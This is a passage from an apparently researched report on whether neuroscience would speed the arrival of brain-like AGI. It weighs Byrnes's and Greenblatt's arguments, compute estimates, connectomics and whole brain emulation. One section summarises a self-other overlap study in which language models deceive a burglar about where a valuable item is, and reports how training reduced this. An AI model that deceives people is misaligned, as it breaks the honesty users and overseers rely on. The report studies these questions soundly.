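The brain-alignment loss falls as the model's internal activity gets better at predicting the scans. To make a version unlike the brain, the researchers reversed this part of the training signal before it reached the main network. The network then learned to remove information about the scans while still predicting words well. For comparison, they trained another version the same way on shuffled scans that no longer matched the text.

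They tested both versions on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. The version made unlike the brain did worse overall, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three models. For the third, GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance when they used the Harry Potter scans and was inconsistent when they used the other scans. A further version, trained to be more like the brain, did better than the comparison versions in every area of language.

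Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-like language models will be safer and more trustworthy, but their experiment measured only likeness to brain activity and skill with language. Better language skill does not necessarily make a model kinder. The result does suggest that brain scans contain information a small model can use, and if anything that information made the model more capable.

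The experiment most closely related to human values borrows an idea from empathy research. When people watch someone else in pain, some of the brain areas that respond to their own pain also become active. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) tried to produce a similar overlap in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model or someone else, then trained the model to make its internal activity more similar for the two. They used no brain recordings. *Understanding Neural Design Principles of Social Instincts*, an entry in a research directory, lists the work alongside Byrnes's.

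In the main test, the model has an expensive possession in one room and a cheap one in another, and a burglar asks which room to search for the expensive one. Carauleanu and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it sent the burglar to the wrong room. After the training, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion. The training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

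These effects are large, and the behaviour matters for safety, but it is doubtful that they show anything like concern for others. Most decent people would lie to a burglar, so the trained models became more honest in a situation where honesty was arguably wrong. A simpler explanation is that the models no longer distinguish clearly between themselves and Bob, so they may answer as though asked which room they would search for the valuable object. They would then name the right room without valuing honesty any more than before.

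Byrnes's account of sympathy suggests that concern for others requires more than overlap between self and other. Ana's brain briefly simulates Ben's distress, which is a kind of overlap, but it also tracks that the distress is Ben's and rewards relieving it. A torturer may simulate his victim's pain vividly and enjoy it. To find out whether overlap training produces concern, researchers would need tests in which the model must give something up to help someone and in which confusing self with other would lead to the wrong answer. They would also need models that plan over long periods, since a model that answers one question at a time provides little evidence of its goals.

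No one has yet built a proposed human social drive into a capable learning agent and tested whether the agent came to care about people. Such concern is possible, since humans have it, but the claim that engineers can reproduce it rests on theory.

### A developer who leaves the drives out

Even a complete account of human kindness would not protect people if a developer did not use it. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of an AI's steering subsystem by whether an AI needs them to be intelligent. A drive such as curiosity may be essential. A drive to be kind to one's friends is part of human nature, but an AI could probably be intelligent without it. A programmer could also invent a drive that no animal has had, such as one to predict stock prices correctly.

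Byrnes would be wrong about this if social drives were necessary for intelligence. Children learn language from people they are attached to, and an agent with no interest in people might never learn enough from them. Developers would then have to include something like the drives just to make their systems work. But psychopaths learn language without difficulty, which is evidence that the full set of social drives isn't necessary. And even if an agent did need an interest in people, developers could supply that much more easily than concern for them.

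Commercial pressure might give developers some reason to build in human values. Customers prefer a pleasant assistant, and Byrnes reports that the idea of AI with human-like social instincts appeals to many people, sometimes including those who want AI development to go faster. But a company can satisfy its customers with an AI that seems kind, and the cheapest way to get one is to reward it for seeming kind. Byrnes also says that most people now working on brain-like AGI either dismiss the danger of extinction or think they have an easy solution. He counts among them colleagues at the Astera Institute, which has its own brain-like AGI project.

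The argument from human kindness is therefore a reason to study the drives, but a much weaker reason to build the rest of the brain. Byrnes asks his readers not to start their own brain-like AGI projects in the belief that they would be the careful ones. He says many existing projects, from OpenAI to Astera, began in much that way and, as far as he can tell, have only made the situation worse.

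## Whether the research would bring brain-like AI closer

Byrnes's plea to would-be builders assumes that their work could succeed. If it fails, or if machine-learning researchers would reach the same design just as soon without it, then discouraging it would not make anyone safer.

### What AI has taken from the brain

The clearest example of AI borrowing from neuroscience is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and others responded to such an edge anywhere within a small region. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network whose layers alternate between detecting a pattern and ignoring its exact position. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network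 to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. They used backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust every connection in the network. This method did not come from brain recordings, and many neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything quite like it.

Temporal-difference learning has a more complicated history. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' theories of how animals learn to expect rewards. Wolfram Schultz later recorded dopamine cells in monkeys and found that they fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and their firing dropped if the juice then didn't come. In the 1990s, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). When expected juice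 doesn't come, the reward r and the next state's predicted value V(s′) are zero, but the current state's predicted value V(s) is positive, so the error is negative.

In this case neuroscience got a theory of dopamine from AI research. AI research contributed again in 2020, when Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind found signs that dopamine cells in mice do something similar to a newer reinforcement learning method, in which a program learns the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

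Fellous and colleagues list more ideas that they say AI took from neuroscience. They liken attention, the central operation of the transformer, to the way the surroundings of a stimulus change a visual cell's response to it. But this similarity doesn't show that attention came from neuroscience, and engineers developed it to help translation programs find the relevant words in a sentence. Their workshop report also describes how far current models differ from the brain: the models break their input into separate tokens, have little feedback between layers, and do dense arithmetic, while the brain's activity is sparse.

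There is a strong case that neuroscience has had little influence on AI since 2017, when the transformer appeared. Language models have improved mainly through more data, more computing and better engineering. Earlier successes inspired by neuroscience came slowly. Nearly thirty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's early recordings and LeCun's network, and another twenty-three before such a network won the leading image-recognition contest. At that pace, a discovery about the cortex made today would not transform AI until the 2070s.

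However, much of that delay came from slow computers and a shortage of labelled pictures, which would not hold back a discovery made now. Also, AI has so far borrowed only fragments of neuroscience. These have been useful only occasionally, but that is weak evidence about how useful a complete account of the cortex would be.

### Why Byrnes expects so much from one discovery

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the cortex has and language models lack. He infers this from the fact that people invented farming, computers and rockets with a brain that evolved for none of them, that the genome specifying this brain is small, and that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language will create one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but he says a language model trained from scratch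 on no grammatical text would not.

If such an algorithm exists, it is odd that nobody has found it, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years earlier, but it does happen. People took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, for example. The Riemann hypothesis also remains unproven despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, though a proof, if someone finds one, may turn out to be short.

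One reader suggested instead that AI researchers have already found much of what the cortex does. He cited Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who has written that machine learning has "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader also pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does. He inferred that these architectures share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Byrnes could reply that they share it because they are all the wrong kind of algorithm.

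Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, provide some evidence for the reader's view. They compared the internal activity of 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the photographs and the language models processed captions. Models that performed better had more brain-like activity (a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models), although nobody had trained them to resemble brains. In models that the researchers followed through training, likeness to the brain increased before performance did.

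So AI can come to represent the world somewhat as brains do without help from neuroscientists. This weakens the case for discouraging research on brain-like representations, since ordinary training may produce them anyway. But similar representations don't show that AI uses the brain's learning algorithm, because two different algorithms can produce similar representations even if one needs a thousand times as many examples.

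#### One graphics card

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI, based on his opinions about what the brain computes. He also expects brain-like AI to need at least roughly a thousand times less training than the language models of 2022, an estimate that is easier to check. GPT-4, his example, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so brain-like AI would need at most about 2 × 10²² by his estimate.

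An H100, a chip that companies use in data centres, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Ten of them running at full speed would take

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 23 days. This is close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects training to take on a few such chips. A gaming card a tenth as fast as one H100 would need about six years, though, and he expects it to take many months. He must therefore have a still smaller requirement in mind when he talks about a single card.

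Another commenter estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, fifteen times as many. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 in 2030. At either price, thousands of organisations could afford the training once they knew the algorithm. But a first attempt at copying the brain might need far more computing than the brain itself does.

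#### Thirty person-years

Byrnes counts his thirty person-years from the point when a brain-like system does something clearly relevant to AGI, such as intellectual work that language models cannot do, rather than from today's knowledge. From that point, he says, fifteen people could build superintelligence in two years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research, most of it done by AIs.

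He expects so little work because a brain-like system could not use imitation as a shortcut and would have to build its understanding from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Anything that could stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it before it could use language or do research. Once it reached human level, its developers could make it larger and faster, copy it, and let the copies share what they learned.

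Neuroscience has also produced many findings that AI developers could use. Byrnes thinks that once people understand in outline how the brain works things out, they will have 100,000 papers describing the details. If a prototype forgets too quickly, for example, its developers could look up how the brain protects memories. This may be optimistic, since nobody knows which details matter, and many papers disagree. But if he is right, there are already enough findings to be dangerous, and working out the missing outline would change when brain-like AI arrives, while one more paper on the details hardly would.

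In June 2025, Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI would "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. He does not rule out an earlier or later date, and he did not change the estimate when he added to the essay in July 2026. One reader thought that even a decade was too soon, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the core algorithm, if there is one. The commenter who estimated the cost of a lifetime of computing put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20% if progress in language models stalled, partly because researchers can now afford many brain-scale experiments.

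### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt accepts that a much better kind of AI may exist, but he doubts it would arrive so suddenly. He also thinks it is more likely than not to be something other than brain-like AI, even if it differs greatly from a language model.

#### Weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a less efficient version that can automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine the early versions with language models, so that the new method joins existing trends gradually. He is not persuaded by the simplicity of the core either. He says someone could explain the core of a modern language model in about thirty pages, yet it took many years of research to develop.

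Another argument that weaker versions could exist comes from evolution, which works by small changes that each have to be useful or at least harmless when they appear. One reader inferred that the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts, perhaps twenty, and that an AI with only some of them would be a weaker or more expensive AGI. Another replied that engineers need not follow evolution's order. Many crude steam engines worked before the modern one was developed, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

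Byrnes answers that weaker versions will exist but will not impress anyone, because language models will already do better at the same tasks. As language models improve, however, a brain-like system has to be more capable before it counts as impressive, so less work remains between that point and superintelligence. The final stretch is therefore short partly because of where Byrnes starts measuring it. There would still be little warning, because governments and companies would ignore the new method until it was nearly finished.

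#### Imitation could be mixed in

Greenblatt thinks developers could have a brain-like system learn from far more imitation than a human brain does. A person can read only a tiny fraction of what people have written, but the system could train on the best of it and become useful before its other ways of learning were fully developed.

Byrnes imagines a device in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say in a given situation. When Bob said something she didn't understand, she would repeat it instead of asking what he meant. Byrnes thinks this would hinder her learning. An AI that relied on imitation would therefore be no better than a language model, and his claim about sudden progress concerns only what comes after that.

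This argument is too hasty. Greenblatt replied that imitation gives language models more than phrases to repeat, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other things. His argument only requires that developers can find some use for imitation, even if the brain's algorithm has no natural place for it. There is a precedent in Go, where the original AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved by playing itself. Greenblatt believes, on circumstantial evidence, that it passed through the human range more slowly than its successor, which used no human games. Imitation gave developers a useful program earlier, and so more time before it became unbeatable.

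#### How much computing separates good from superhuman

Byrnes had used AlphaZero as an example of a system that needed little extra work to get from skilled human play to far beyond it. Greenblatt tried to measure the distance. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median of human Go players and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5, a gap of 5.5. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, went from about the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. He took this and other evidence to mean that ten times more computing buys 2 to 4 standard deviations. If it buys s, then the multiple needed to cross the gap is

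10^(5.5/s)

Greenblatt rounds the answer to between 30 and 300, a range that he calls very small in some ways but also "not that small".

He did not expect AI in general to improve this quickly. In the same comment, he expected about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. He defended that figure in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published a day after Byrnes's essay. There he warns that comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look too fast. He also considers human brains, in which greater volume is associated with slightly higher IQ. The table applies the formula to each of his estimates.

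| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Increase needed to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's preferred estimate, mainly from language models | 1.2 | 38,000 times |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 24 to 560 times |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 8 to 560 times |

The choice of evidence makes an enormous difference. Greenblatt prefers the lowest rate because he is mostly predicting the future of today's machine learning. For an AI that ran the brain's algorithm, evidence from the brain might be the better guide, and it supports Byrnes's view. But the correlation between brain size and IQ is weak, and Greenblatt extrapolates it from differences of about 12% in volume to a tenfold increase. His preferred figure also assumes that developers use part of each gain to run more copies at higher speed, so they could cross the gap with less if they used it all to increase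 ability.

#### Whether efficiency takes years

The dispute then depends on how quickly people could make a wasteful brain-like system efficient. Greenblatt imagines a first version that needs a thousand times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime. By the commenter's estimate of a lifetime's computing, that is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, fifteen times as many as training GPT-4 took. Only a large company could pay for it, and reducing the computing to human level would take a while.

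After asking Greenblatt which improvements had made language models more efficient to train, Byrnes looked into the question himself in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He draws on work by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, whose *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments with the main innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and they attributed less than another tenfold gain to innovations they had not tested. Byrnes says most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer and from a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so their benefits look like steady progress as models grow.

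Byrnes concludes that when people find a new method, they soon get close to the best it can do. Apart from the transformer and that correction, he credits better learning algorithms with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. He first estimated a three- to fivefold gain, but raised the figure after readers objected. One listed more than a dozen recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Another argued that small experiments could miss improvements that only matter in large models. Byrnes has never trained a language model and does not regard the history as strong evidence either way.

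Better measurements would not settle whether language models are improving slowly because they are near the limit of their method, as Byrnes thinks, or because better versions exist but are hard to find. If a new brain-like system improved just as slowly, its developers might be stuck for years with something a thousand times less efficient than a brain.

Go is a closer comparison, because AlphaGo Zero also learned without human examples. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, who works on neural networks for robots, said that by 2020 an open-source project called KataGo had cut the computing needed to train a strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40. He was not certain that KataGo was as strong as DeepMind's programs. AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, so efficiency improved roughly 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes between five and six years. KataGo came from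 David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, not from a large laboratory. The example therefore supports Greenblatt's view that the gain would take years, but it also suggests that Byrnes may be right that few people would be needed.

Language models offer a faster precedent. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates how quickly the amount of training needed to reach a given level of ability falls. It forecasts a 20-fold drop over the coming year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. A thousandfold gap would close in 2.3 years at the 20-fold rate, ten years at the 2-fold rate and sixteen months at the 200-fold rate. But developers who are catching up can learn from models that have already reached that level, and the first builders of brain-like AI would have no such help.

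Greenblatt's objections make a jump from obscurity to superintelligence within weeks look unlikely, though even a few years would give governments little time to respond. If Byrnes is right, the unimpressive research going on now determines when powerful brain-like AI arrives. If Greenblatt is right, the timing depends more on large companies with large computers, and people could wait for a weak version to appear before deciding how much to restrain the research.

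### Who is trying to build it

The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, copies the cortex most openly. Hawkins believes that each of the cortex's repeating columns learns models of whole objects by tracking how a sense organ moves over them, and that the columns then vote on what the object is. Monty, the project's open-source system based on this principle, has learned to recognise several dozen household objects but is far from being able to found a company. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argued that machines with a copy of the cortex but none of the older brain's drives, which Byrnes thinks make people kind, would not threaten humanity's existence.

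The Astera Institute's AGI laboratory, Obelisk, also says that cognitive science and neuroscience heavily inspire its methods. It aims to build agents that keep adapting to a changing world, plan at several levels, and work out which of their past actions earned a reward. These abilities closely match Byrnes's description of a brain-like agent.

LeCun draws more on the brain's general plan. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company, now called AMI Labs, to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes the kind of design he has in mind. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, a fixed module supplies the equivalent of pain and hunger, and a trainable critic predicts future levels of both. He matches most of these components to parts of the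 brain. Their networks would still learn by backpropagation, so he does not need to know how the cortex learns. LeCun also took part in the workshop that produced the report by Fellous and colleagues.

David Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a superintelligence that learns from its own experience instead of human data. He is modeling it on AlphaZero. The project is connected to the brain mainly through the long exchange of ideas between reinforcement learning and the study of animal learning.

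This report defines brain-like AI by how it learns and plans, so LeCun or Silver could build it without drawing on any more neuroscience. Discouraging neuroscience would hardly slow either of them. It could slow the Thousand Brains Project and Astera, which depend on neuroscience, but neither has shown a system that rivals language models at intellectual work. The research that is easiest to discourage this way is therefore not obviously the most likely to succeed.

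Byrnes says almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken.

### If language models find the design

Language models, rather than human researchers, may find the new algorithm. Many people who expect superintelligence soon think that these models will take over AI research and discover whatever comes next. Byrnes doubts that they will become researchers in their own right. He expects them to help as programming tools and search engines have.

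The comparison with search engines has become less convincing since OpenAI's model produced its new mathematics. A learning algorithm, like a formal proof, is fairly easy to check, because researchers can train a small system with it and see how fast the system learns. Language models do best at problems whose answers are easy to check. Byrnes could still be right if the algorithm depends on a large body of ideas that nobody has written down, but he thinks its core is fairly simple, which makes it more plausible that a language model could find it.

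Discouraging the research would achieve less if language models could find the algorithm by themselves. Suppose that people would find the algorithm in 2040 with brain research and in 2048 without it. Stopping the research would then delay the discovery by eight years if language models played no part, by three if they would find the algorithm in 2043, and not at all if they would find it in 2035.

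Those dates assume that the models' progress does not depend on the research, but models learn from published papers. A model that could read all 100,000 of them and keep track of where they conflict might find the outline that no human has found. If so, research published now could help a model succeed sooner, even if no human reader ever sees its importance. This gives some reason to worry even about neuroscience that currently has no connection with AI. Stopping new work would also leave the existing papers available to anyone with a good enough model.

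Byrnes says he is not sure he cares whether language models make the discovery, because the dangerous period begins once the new kind of AI exists, and most of the field is already working on the period before it. But who makes the discovery affects what happens next. A researcher working in the open would probably publish the algorithm, and Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups could then use it. If a model inside a company made the discovery, the company would learn of it first and could keep the algorithm secret, using its lead to test the new AI slowly. Byrnes thinks this is the only realistic way to slow the final stage on purpose, and that it would gain months at best.

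## Which kinds of brain research help safety more than capability

If nobody could slow the final stage by more than months, researchers would have to finish most of the safety work before the algorithm arrived. Some brain research would help with that work, but some would only make the algorithm arrive sooner.

In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, Byrnes describes a mistake he has complained about for years. Researchers discover something that alignment will need and publish it, without noticing that developers can't build AGI without it. Somebody would therefore have found it before AGI arrived anyway, and publishing it early only brings AGI closer. By this reasoning, the findings most worth speeding up are those that safety needs but that aren't required to build AGI.

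### Algorithms, inspection, recordings and chips

The cortex's learning algorithm fails this test most clearly. Safety researchers could use it to train small brain-like agents and see whether decent values form before the agents learn to profit from lapses. But developers could start building with it immediately, and they would only need a system that works. Money is already going into the search for it. According to the emulation essay, a company called Flourish has $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to collect brain data "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". The essay describes another group, Astera Neuro, as having a similar plan and similar funding.

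Inspecting AI with methods from neuroscience favors safety over capability much more. It can help a developer find out why a model fails, and perhaps suggest a better design. A safety researcher can use it to look for signs of deception or to check whether a model's concept of harm matches ours. Both can start with existing models, so safety work does not have to wait for a breakthrough in brain science.

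One complication is that Mineault and colleagues also want to bring methods for inspecting AI back into neuroscience. One commenter on the emulation essay doubted that brain scans would reveal how intelligence works, because researchers can already read every activation in a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks. Better inspection methods would make this argument less reassuring, since researchers could also use them on a simulated cortex.

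Training AI on brain recordings would benefit safety and capability more evenly. Mineault and colleagues hope it will help systems learn from a few examples and cope with unfamiliar situations, which any developer would want. Safety researchers might get a network that is harder to fool, which they could use to supply an agent's reward. The capability gains will probably come first, because developers can measure them on ordinary benchmarks, while nobody has a good test of whether brain data improves a model's motives. So far the gains are small. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that much of NeuroAI has aimed at capability, but argue that several of their proposals could improve safety without greatly increasing capability.

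Brain-like chips offer developers lower running costs but offer safety researchers almost nothing. They would matter more if AI had to imitate individual neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, notes that cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second. A simulation that updates every connection 10,000 times a second therefore wastes more than 99.9% of its updates, and a chip that computes only when a signal arrives would avoid this. But the memo also estimates that better software on ordinary chips could make the simulation 10 to 50 times faster, so special chips may not make much difference even here.

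### Drives before the cortex

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes proposes a way to make brain research happen in a safer order. Connectomics produces wiring maps of brains, called connectomes, and "x-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.

Byrnes wants researchers to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially how they produce social instincts, and the cortex much later. Developers would then have a way to make brain-like AI compassionate by the time they could build it. If researchers understand the cortex first, people will be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI and may want to make them compassionate without knowing how.

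Byrnes thinks neuroscience is now proceeding in the dangerous order. Almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They want to know how reward changes what the brain has learned, and pay little attention to how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it is fairly uniform, while the steering subsystem contains a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as tracking loneliness. In his comments on the emulation essay, he estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

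Connectomics could speed this up by mapping all the groups at once. Researchers have traced the hypothalamic circuits for hunger in detail because of their relevance to obesity, but they have mostly neglected circuits that have no link to a well-studied disease. A map would help them choose which groups deserve slow, careful experiments. They would still need to do those experiments and have a theory of what a compassion circuit looks like. The map would ideally be of a human brain, because Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

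He expects the same map to reveal much less about how the cortex learns. It would mostly record what one cortex had already learned, just as the final settings of a chess program record its skill but not the procedure that trained it. Connectomics would therefore speed up work on drives more than work on the cortex.

#### Curiosity and other useful drives

Some drives, such as curiosity, make an agent more capable. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave a game-playing program extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens. The program beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that gives points so rarely that programs learning from points alone had made little progress. A study of how the brain rewards curiosity might therefore help developers build more capable agents as much as it helps safety researchers.

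Byrnes says that work on reward functions is almost entirely unnecessary for creating AGI, and usually not even slightly helpful. Curiosity is an exception, since he has also said that an AI may need it to be intelligent. The exception is probably small, because developers can invent a curiosity reward, test it in a game and keep it if the score rises. Burda and colleagues built one without a map of the brainstem. Developers have no comparable score for compassion, so they have more to learn about it from the brain, the only system known to have it.

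But the proposal can't treat all research on these parts of the brain as safe. If children have an unusually good way of choosing what to explore, and this is part of what language models lack, publishing how it works could be dangerous. A survey of every circuit might find it by accident, though a project on loneliness or sympathy is unlikely to.

#### Whether safe research can solve the problem

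The emulation essay argues that work on reward functions is probably safe and worth doing, but unlikely to succeed, partly because it is safe. An agent's values have to survive as it learns and modifies itself, a property called reflective stability. The essay argues that nobody can understand this property without also understanding the core of intelligence, which is the dangerous knowledge that the drives-first proposal tries to avoid.

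Byrnes replied that we don't hold future generations to this standard. He said we can't predict what our descendants will decide but can hope they have good dispositions, and he would settle for the same in an AI. The author answered that we have reason to trust our descendants' values because they will be human, whereas somebody has to design an AI's values.

Even a correct account of compassion might fail in an agent that can rewrite itself, and researchers might not find out until they had such an agent. But it would be a much better starting point than no account, and getting it early would do little harm if it revealed nothing about the cortex.

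### What a wiring map reveals about the cortex

A map of a whole brain would include the cortex, so publishing it might help people who want to copy the cortex. The emulation essay says it is unclear how much connectomics alone would contribute, but expresses concern about anything that erodes the "security-through-obscurity" that now protects the brain's algorithms.

Byrnes replies that the cortex has already lost most of this protection. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and catalogued which genes each type of cell uses. The MICrONS project mapped more than 500 million connections in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons there. Byrnes thinks a map of the whole brain would be very unlikely to show anything about a cortical column that smaller studies had not measured long ago. Marblestone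 and Payne add that the existing large maps cover pieces of cortex and leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. Researchers would therefore learn more about drives than about the cortex from the next map.

Byrnes's argument that maps record only what a brain has learned is convincing for a single map, but less so for a technology that makes maps cheap. If mapping a mouse brain became routine, researchers could train some mice on a task, leave others untrained, and compare the wiring of both groups at several ages. These comparisons would contain much more information about how the cortex learns than one map, which shows a brain at a single moment, though researchers would still have to infer the learning rule from the differences.

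Mapping only the deep structures would avoid most of this danger. The memo estimates that scanning a whole human brain with an optimised version of today's cheapest method would cost perhaps $4 billion. The hypothalamus takes up roughly 4 of the brain's 1,200 cubic centimetres, so scanning it would cost about $13 million if the cost fell in proportion to volume. Scanning the brainstem would cost extra. But a partial map would cut off the connections to the cortex and amygdala, and on Byrnes's account of sympathy, those connections carry the information about what other people feel.

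A map of the human brain may also come too late to make the first brain-like AI systems safe. In 2023, Byrnes wrote that he was "not crazy" to hope for a map of a whole primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the first map of an adult fruit fly's brain replied that even a mouse brain would take about a decade, and that even this estimate was somewhat optimistic. People still had to check the computer's tracing of each neuron. Byrnes has more recently mentioned a basic human map in 2040, 2050 or later.

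Byrnes accepts that even his ideal mapping project might bring AGI closer, but he thinks the chance is small enough to be worth taking because the project would probably teach researchers something important about alignment. The essay's author, who thinks AGI is probably more than twenty years away, would not shorten a thirty-year pause to twenty-eight years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. The author says these may be "straw numbers", but they illustrate why the two disagree. Byrnes does not expect a long pause, so he would lose less by shortening it.

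### Emulating a whole person

Whole brain emulation is the hardest kind to judge, because complete success would help safety the most. A faithful emulation would keep the original person's concern for others, and developers could run many copies of it to work on alignment. Byrnes says people worried about AI, including him, have traditionally considered whole brain emulation desirable but unrealistic.

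The 2026 essay argues that attempts at whole brain emulation are harmful by default. It claims that solving almost all of the problem would be wonderful, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be bad, and that most projects that make progress will end up in that range. The essay calls their products partial brain emulations. A partial emulation might be a working piece of cortex or a model of a single neuron that stays accurate for a long time. It could be useful to an AI developer without talking or behaving like a person.

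The argument depends on capability being easier to copy than character. Suppose a project can reproduce how a person responds over thirty seconds, but does not know how her neurons change over days. It could use machine learning to find a rule for those changes, choosing whichever one made the emulation perform well. The emulation would then learn differently from her and become less like her the longer it ran. The project would also have shown AI companies how to turn an incomplete brain emulation into a capable machine. Similarly, a company could take an accurate emulation of a mouse's cortex, make it much larger and train it, without waiting for an emulation of a human cortex.

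Some invented numbers show how much depends on the odds. Suppose a finished emulation is worth 100 and a project that stalls in the harmful range costs 20. A project with a 10% chance of finishing and a 60% chance of stalling there has an expected value of

0.10 × 100 − 0.60 × 20 = −2

If the chance of finishing were 15% and the chance of stalling 55%, the value would be +4. With these values, the attempt is worthwhile only if stalling is less than five times as likely as finishing. According to the essay, finishing is very difficult, but nobody has good estimates of either probability or of how much harm a stalled project would do.

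#### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier form of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned that a push towards emulation might instead produce "neuromorphic" AI (as distinct from neuromorphic chips), which imitates some of the cortex's organisation but does not reproduce neurons closely enough to emulate anyone. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, quotes him as saying that AI based on partial emulations would probably come first even if emulation research went quickly. Daniel Eth (2017) reports that Bostrom considered this a less safe route to AGI than either faithful emulation or AI designed from scratch. Neuromorphic AI would be messier than a design from scratch and therefore harder to align.

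Bostrom also saw a danger if emulation research succeeded completely. A more powerful kind of AI would probably follow emulations, so humanity would have to survive two transitions instead of one. If emulation was certain to come before AI anyway, he thought hurrying it would be a mistake, because a later arrival would leave more time to work on controlling superintelligence.

#### Replies

Byrnes thinks a project could not practically avoid revealing the brain's algorithm by copying the brain without understanding it. He says the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. Researchers trying to emulate a brain would similarly have to learn which of its details matter, and by the time they knew enough to emulate a person, they would know enough to build brain-like AI. He therefore agrees with the essay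 about projects that aim at a true human emulation. He is more hopeful about having human wiring maps ready in advance, because emulation might then arrive almost as early as brain-like AI or, with great secrecy and luck, a few years before it.

A project could also leave out learning, which is the dangerous part, and copy only the brain's fast electrical activity. The emulation would then be accurate for only seconds or minutes, and it couldn't form lasting memories or develop a new idea over several days. The essay's author thinks it would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

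Another commenter thought leaks from emulation projects hardly matter, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without them. The author pointed out that people want emulations because they expect a human mind to have some decisive ability that AI lacks. If they are right, putting that ability into a computer gives AI companies something new to copy. The commenter's argument works better for someone who expects AI to overtake emulations regardless, but that person has little reason to fund emulation.

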